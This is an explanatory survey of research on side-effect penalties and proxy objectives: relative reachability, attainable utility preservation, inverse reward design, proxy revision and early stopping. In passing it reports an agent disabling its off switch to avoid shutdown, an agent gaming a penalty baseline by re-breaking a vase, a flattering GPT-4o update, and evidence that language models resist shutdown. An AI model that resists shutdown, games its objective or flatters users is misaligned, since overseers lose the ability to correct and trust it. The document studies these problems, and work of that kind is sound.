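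A constraint can also work where a small weight fails. A weight of one millionth on temperature did not prevent the reactor's five-hour runaway, but a limit of 1 degree would prevent it, whatever the horizon. But the controller needs a thermometer to stay within the limit when anything other than its own valve heats the reactor. The designer also has to know that temperature matters, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is difficult to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

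A constraint broad enough to cover unknown variables may forbid the task itself. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. If the agent must never do anything irreversible, it cannot break the eggs. The paper instead proposes a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

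### Penalising lost options

At each step, their agent receives the task reward minus β times a deviation d, which measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state s′. The measure they recommend is relative reachability. Let R(s; z) be the reachability of state z from state s, defined as the expected value of γ^N when the agent heads for z by the best route and N is the number of steps it takes. If z is out of reach, R is 0. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states:

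d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

The sum runs over every state z, and |S| is the number of states.

Suppose a room contains ten vases, all intact in the baseline, and let γ be 1, so that only irreversible changes count. The agent can break a vase but not mend it. Breaking one vase puts half of all arrangements out of reach, so d is 0.5. After two it is 0.75, and after ten it is 0.999. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, would reach its maximum at the first vase and give the agent no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability penalizes each additional break, but not in proportion to the damage, since the tenth vase adds only 0.001.

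Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachability with the ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward of type i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

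R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, with values of 12 and 8 if the agent does nothing, so the scale is 20. Walking through a vase would change these values to 4 and 7, for a penalty of 9. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, this reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 9/20, or 0.30. Walking around the vase might change each value by 0.1 and reduce the reward by less than 0.01. The agent therefore walks around the vase unless walking through it earns about 0.3 more reward.

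The scaling limits how large λ can be. In the test environments, reaching the goal earned 1 and ended the episode, so the agent could collect no more auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing therefore equaled the scale, which left a net reward of 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agents never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

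### Compared with what?

Both penalties compare the world with a baseline, and a poorly chosen baseline can lead an agent to cause harm that it would have avoided without the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a gridworld with a conveyor belt. In one version, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the other, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square.

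When the baseline was the starting state, an obvious choice, the agent took the sushi dish off the belt to keep the person from eating it. Once the sushi is eaten, no action can bring it back, so the agent loses access to every state that contains it.

Another baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the vase breaks in that world, so an agent that rescues it is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent collected its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

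The third option, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that step, from wherever things stand. The agent pays once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. The table shows the results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the dish away | rescues the vase |
| Never having acted | leaves the dish | rescues the vase, then breaks it |
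| Doing nothing at this step | leaves the dish | rescues the vase |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, on a scale where 0 is the undesired behaviour and 1 is the best possible performance.

Stepwise inaction misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. Both groups therefore compare simulated futures in which the agent does nothing further, which requires a model of the environment.

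Even then, the baseline determines which variables count. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the penalty doesn't cover spilling it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to specify such a baseline for each task.

In the reactor, the same baseline would discourage valve movements that raise the temperature. But it would give the controller no reason to cool a reactor that is already too hot, because leaving the valve alone never incurs a penalty, even while the error grows on its own. AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it would also count the cooling as a change.

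Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses, and one of their gridworlds illustrates why. In it, an agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off switch. Staying on increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from disabling the switch. Penalising change in either direction does, provided the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. One step before shutdown becomes certain, disabling the switch is worth 250 and waiting is worth 249, so a comparison over a single step gives a penalty of only 1. A comparison that continues past the shutdown gives about 250. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also impede desirable changes.

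Turner and colleagues tested the full version of AUP in five gridworlds, and it produced the best outcome in all of them. Relative reachability produced the best outcome in three when its baseline was the world in which the agent never acted, and an ordinary Q-learner did so in two. Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's advantage mostly to its baseline and to penalising gains, and they expect relative reachability to pass all five if it used the same baseline and also penalised gains.

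### Which goals should the agent preserve?

In those tests, the auxiliary rewards were random numbers assigned to states, unrelated to crates, vases or people, and five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others, so an agent that protects a few arbitrary goals also protects goals nobody listed. This works only if the damage affects the agent's ability to achieve some auxiliary goal. If every auxiliary goal concerned room temperature, a furnace would incur no penalty for cracking a piano's soundboard.

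The designer can use this dependence deliberately. Turner and colleagues suggest first training an agent to handle vases, to clean and to make widgets, and then using what it learned as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. The penalty would then apply to anything the agent did that interfered with vases, cleanliness or the equipment. Krakovna and colleagues similarly propose weighting the states in their sum by how much people care about reaching them. Either change helps the penalty protect the chosen variables, but the designer again has to choose them.

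Random rewards are hard to learn in larger worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agents earned reward for creating gray cells or removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much an agent disturbed green cells, which the reward omitted.

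They used a single auxiliary reward. An agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number served as the reward. The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, easy version | higher | 28% |
| Create gray cells, more green cells present | lower | 63% |
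| Create gray cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task, but only by about a quarter on the last one. A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value reduced them more on that task, and also when more green cells were present, but agents with this penalty earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, these agents usually earned nothing, probably because much of the penalty was for changes they had not caused.

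The auxiliary goal mattered here too. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned number with a random combination of pixels, the penalty did nothing useful on the red-cell task. The results of using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one surprised them, because more goals had reduced side effects in the small gridworlds. With a high enough λ, the agents stopped moving. The researchers ran the main tests in the environments the agents had trained in, but in a separate test where every episode was new, AUP still caused fewer side effects than training without a penalty.

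### A penalty for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply an AUP-style penalty to agents built on language models. They replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from separate overseers, which can be other language models. If q_i(s, a) is overseer i's score for an action and a₀ is a designated safe action, the agent chooses the action that maximises

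U(s, a) − λ · Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

The method also adjusts λ automatically, changing it after each step by η(loss − α), where α is the violation rate the designer will accept. With α = 0.15 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.085 and a clean step lowers it by 0.015, so λ stays level when violations occur on 15 percent of steps.

One test used a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of games annotated for ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions for usefulness, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored them on one ethical dimension, such as honesty or fairness. The figures are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

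| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safe action | 0% | 35.0 |

At the loosest setting, the agent committed far fewer violations for about the same reward. Stricter settings cost reward.

This is good evidence that the penalty can work with current models, but not that it can protect variables nobody has thought of. Overman and Bayati told each overseer which ethical dimension to judge and defined the safe action as the one with the fewest violations. Their method also needed a count of violations after every step to adjust λ, and they acknowledge that such feedback is often sparse or unreliable outside a test. They also consider the method less suitable for very rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run rate.

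### Reading the objective as evidence

Penalizing change assumes that the stated objective is correct but incomplete. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent instead treats the objective as evidence about what the designer wants.

In their example, a designer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training world contains only grass, dirt and the target, but the robot later has to work in a world that also contains lava, which Alice never thought about. A robot that optimizes her reward function as written has no incentive to avoid the lava.

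The method assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it, that designers are likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour with high true utility in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward:

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) · P(true reward)

Suppose grass is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If it is harmful, there is a 0.9 probability that Alice writes a proxy that avoids grass. If it is harmless, the probability is 0.1, because the detour would waste time. When the robot receives a proxy that avoids grass, the probability that grass is harmful rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

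The proxy provides no such evidence about lava, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as before. The training world had no lava, so any value for it would have led to the same behaviour there, and Alice had no reason to prefer one value to another.

The method adds risk aversion because uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and the robot can either cross two such squares or take a detour worth −4. Crossing is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses. In the worst case, crossing is worth −20, so a robot that maximises its worst-case reward takes the detour. According to *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), the robot can take the worst case for each state or for the whole route, or it can compare each state's reward with that of some reference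 features. Such a robot is cautious about anything unfamiliar, so in this example it would avoid the lava even if each square were really worth +10.

The robot must also be able to tell lava apart from familiar terrain. If its only features were "grass", "dirt" and "target", and lava registered as dirt, no candidate reward function could value the two differently, so the robot would be as confident about lava as about dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested versions with and without a feature for lava. In the versions without one, the robot still avoided lava by using risk-averse planning and raw observations in which lava looked different from familiar terrain.

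Krakovna and colleagues object that the method assumes the proxy is correct in the training environment. Suppose a vase had stood on the shortest path in that environment, and Alice forgot to include it in the proxy. With the same probabilities as for grass, she would have written a proxy that protects the vase 90 percent of the time if it mattered and 10 percent of the time if it didn't. The omission therefore lowers the robot's probability that the vase matters from 0.5 to 0.1. The method makes the robot uncertain about variables that were absent during design, but if Alice omits a variable that was present, the robot infers that she probably doesn't care about it.

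The state of the world can provide information missing from the reward function. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli describe a method by Shah and colleagues (2019) that uses this information. If a room full of people still has intact vases, the people have probably been taking care not to break them. Krakovna and colleagues expect this method to have the same problems as any penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline. For example, the agent might take away the sushi.

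### Revising the proxy

People can also correct an objective after seeing its effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this as checks at regular intervals, when the designer can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

Without further assumptions, frequent checks do not guarantee any gain, because between two checks the system could raise a proxy attribute slightly while lowering an omitted one enormously. The best result the designer can guarantee is no gain, by switching the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which reduces omitted attributes only to free resources for the attributes in the proxy.

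At each check, the designer builds the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the true utility gained per unit of resource. Within some region around the current state, any rise in this proxy provably raises true utility too. The system must be slow enough to stay within that region until the next check.

In the two-feature example, the smaller feature always has the higher sensitivity. Suppose the world starts at (4, 2) and the designer checks each time the proxy has risen by 0.5:

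| Proxy since the last check | x | y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3.84 | 2.5 | 6.34 |
| y | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| y | 3.12 | 3.5 | 6.62 |
| x | 3.62 | 2.95 | 6.57 |

The total falls on the last step because the move takes the world past the even split. More frequent checks would keep the total closer to its maximum of 6.64. If y had been the proxy permanently, the total would have fallen to 4.25.

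With more attributes, this procedure can stall before reaching the optimum, because its guarantee ends once the most sensitive attributes are tied. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid this by combining revision with constraints. At each check, the proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the others fixed. They prove that this method converges to the best feasible state if true utility is concave, the constraint is convex, both are smooth, and the compactness condition holds.

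Suppose their content recommender starts with ad revenue at 9, engagement quality and diversity at 3 each, and well-being at 1. The total is 16, and the sum of the squares is at its limit of 100. Well-being is the most sensitive and revenue the least, so the system optimises those two together, which brings both to 6.40 and the total to 18.81. It then pairs one of the attributes at 6.40 with one at 3, which brings both to 5. In the third round it pairs the other two, which brings them to 5 as well and the total to its maximum of 20.

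Neth objects that the procedure requires measurements that designers lacked, which is why they needed a proxy in the first place. In the recommender example, the designers left out well-being because it is extremely hard to measure, yet it is the first attribute the procedure adds. Calculating sensitivities requires measuring true utility, and a system can hardly hold an attribute fixed if nobody can measure it. The proof also relies on the compactness condition, which Neth considers too restrictive.

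### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a weaker rule, which he calls chill optimization. The designer starts with the best available proxy, stops the system when true utility begins to fall, then looks for a better proxy and starts again. The designer needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much or why. Karwowski and colleagues proposed a similar early-stopping rule for reinforcement learning.

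Starting from (3, 3) with x as the proxy, a designer who notices the fall immediately keeps almost all of the possible gain. If the designer notices only when x has reached 4, the gain is gone, and when x reaches 4.2 the total is down to 4.90.

The rule limits the damage, but it doesn't lead to the best feasible state. It also doesn't guarantee an improvement, since true utility may fall from the start.

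Neth's main reservation is that people often can't tell whether true utility is rising or falling, especially if it depends on things they can't measure or the harm appears late. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but pre-release user ratings had given it no reason to hold the update back. Using several proxies helps only if at least one of them depends on the missing variable.

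Even a correctly observed decline in true utility may have a cause other than the system. A natural disaster could lower utility while the system was doing good, and stopping the system would then make matters worse. Unrelated improvements could also hide harm the system was causing.

The rule also assumes that people can and will switch the system off, but institutions may have legal or other reasons to keep using a failing proxy. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though he says it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks it is probably easier to build a system that people can switch off than to build the best proxy for every state of the world.
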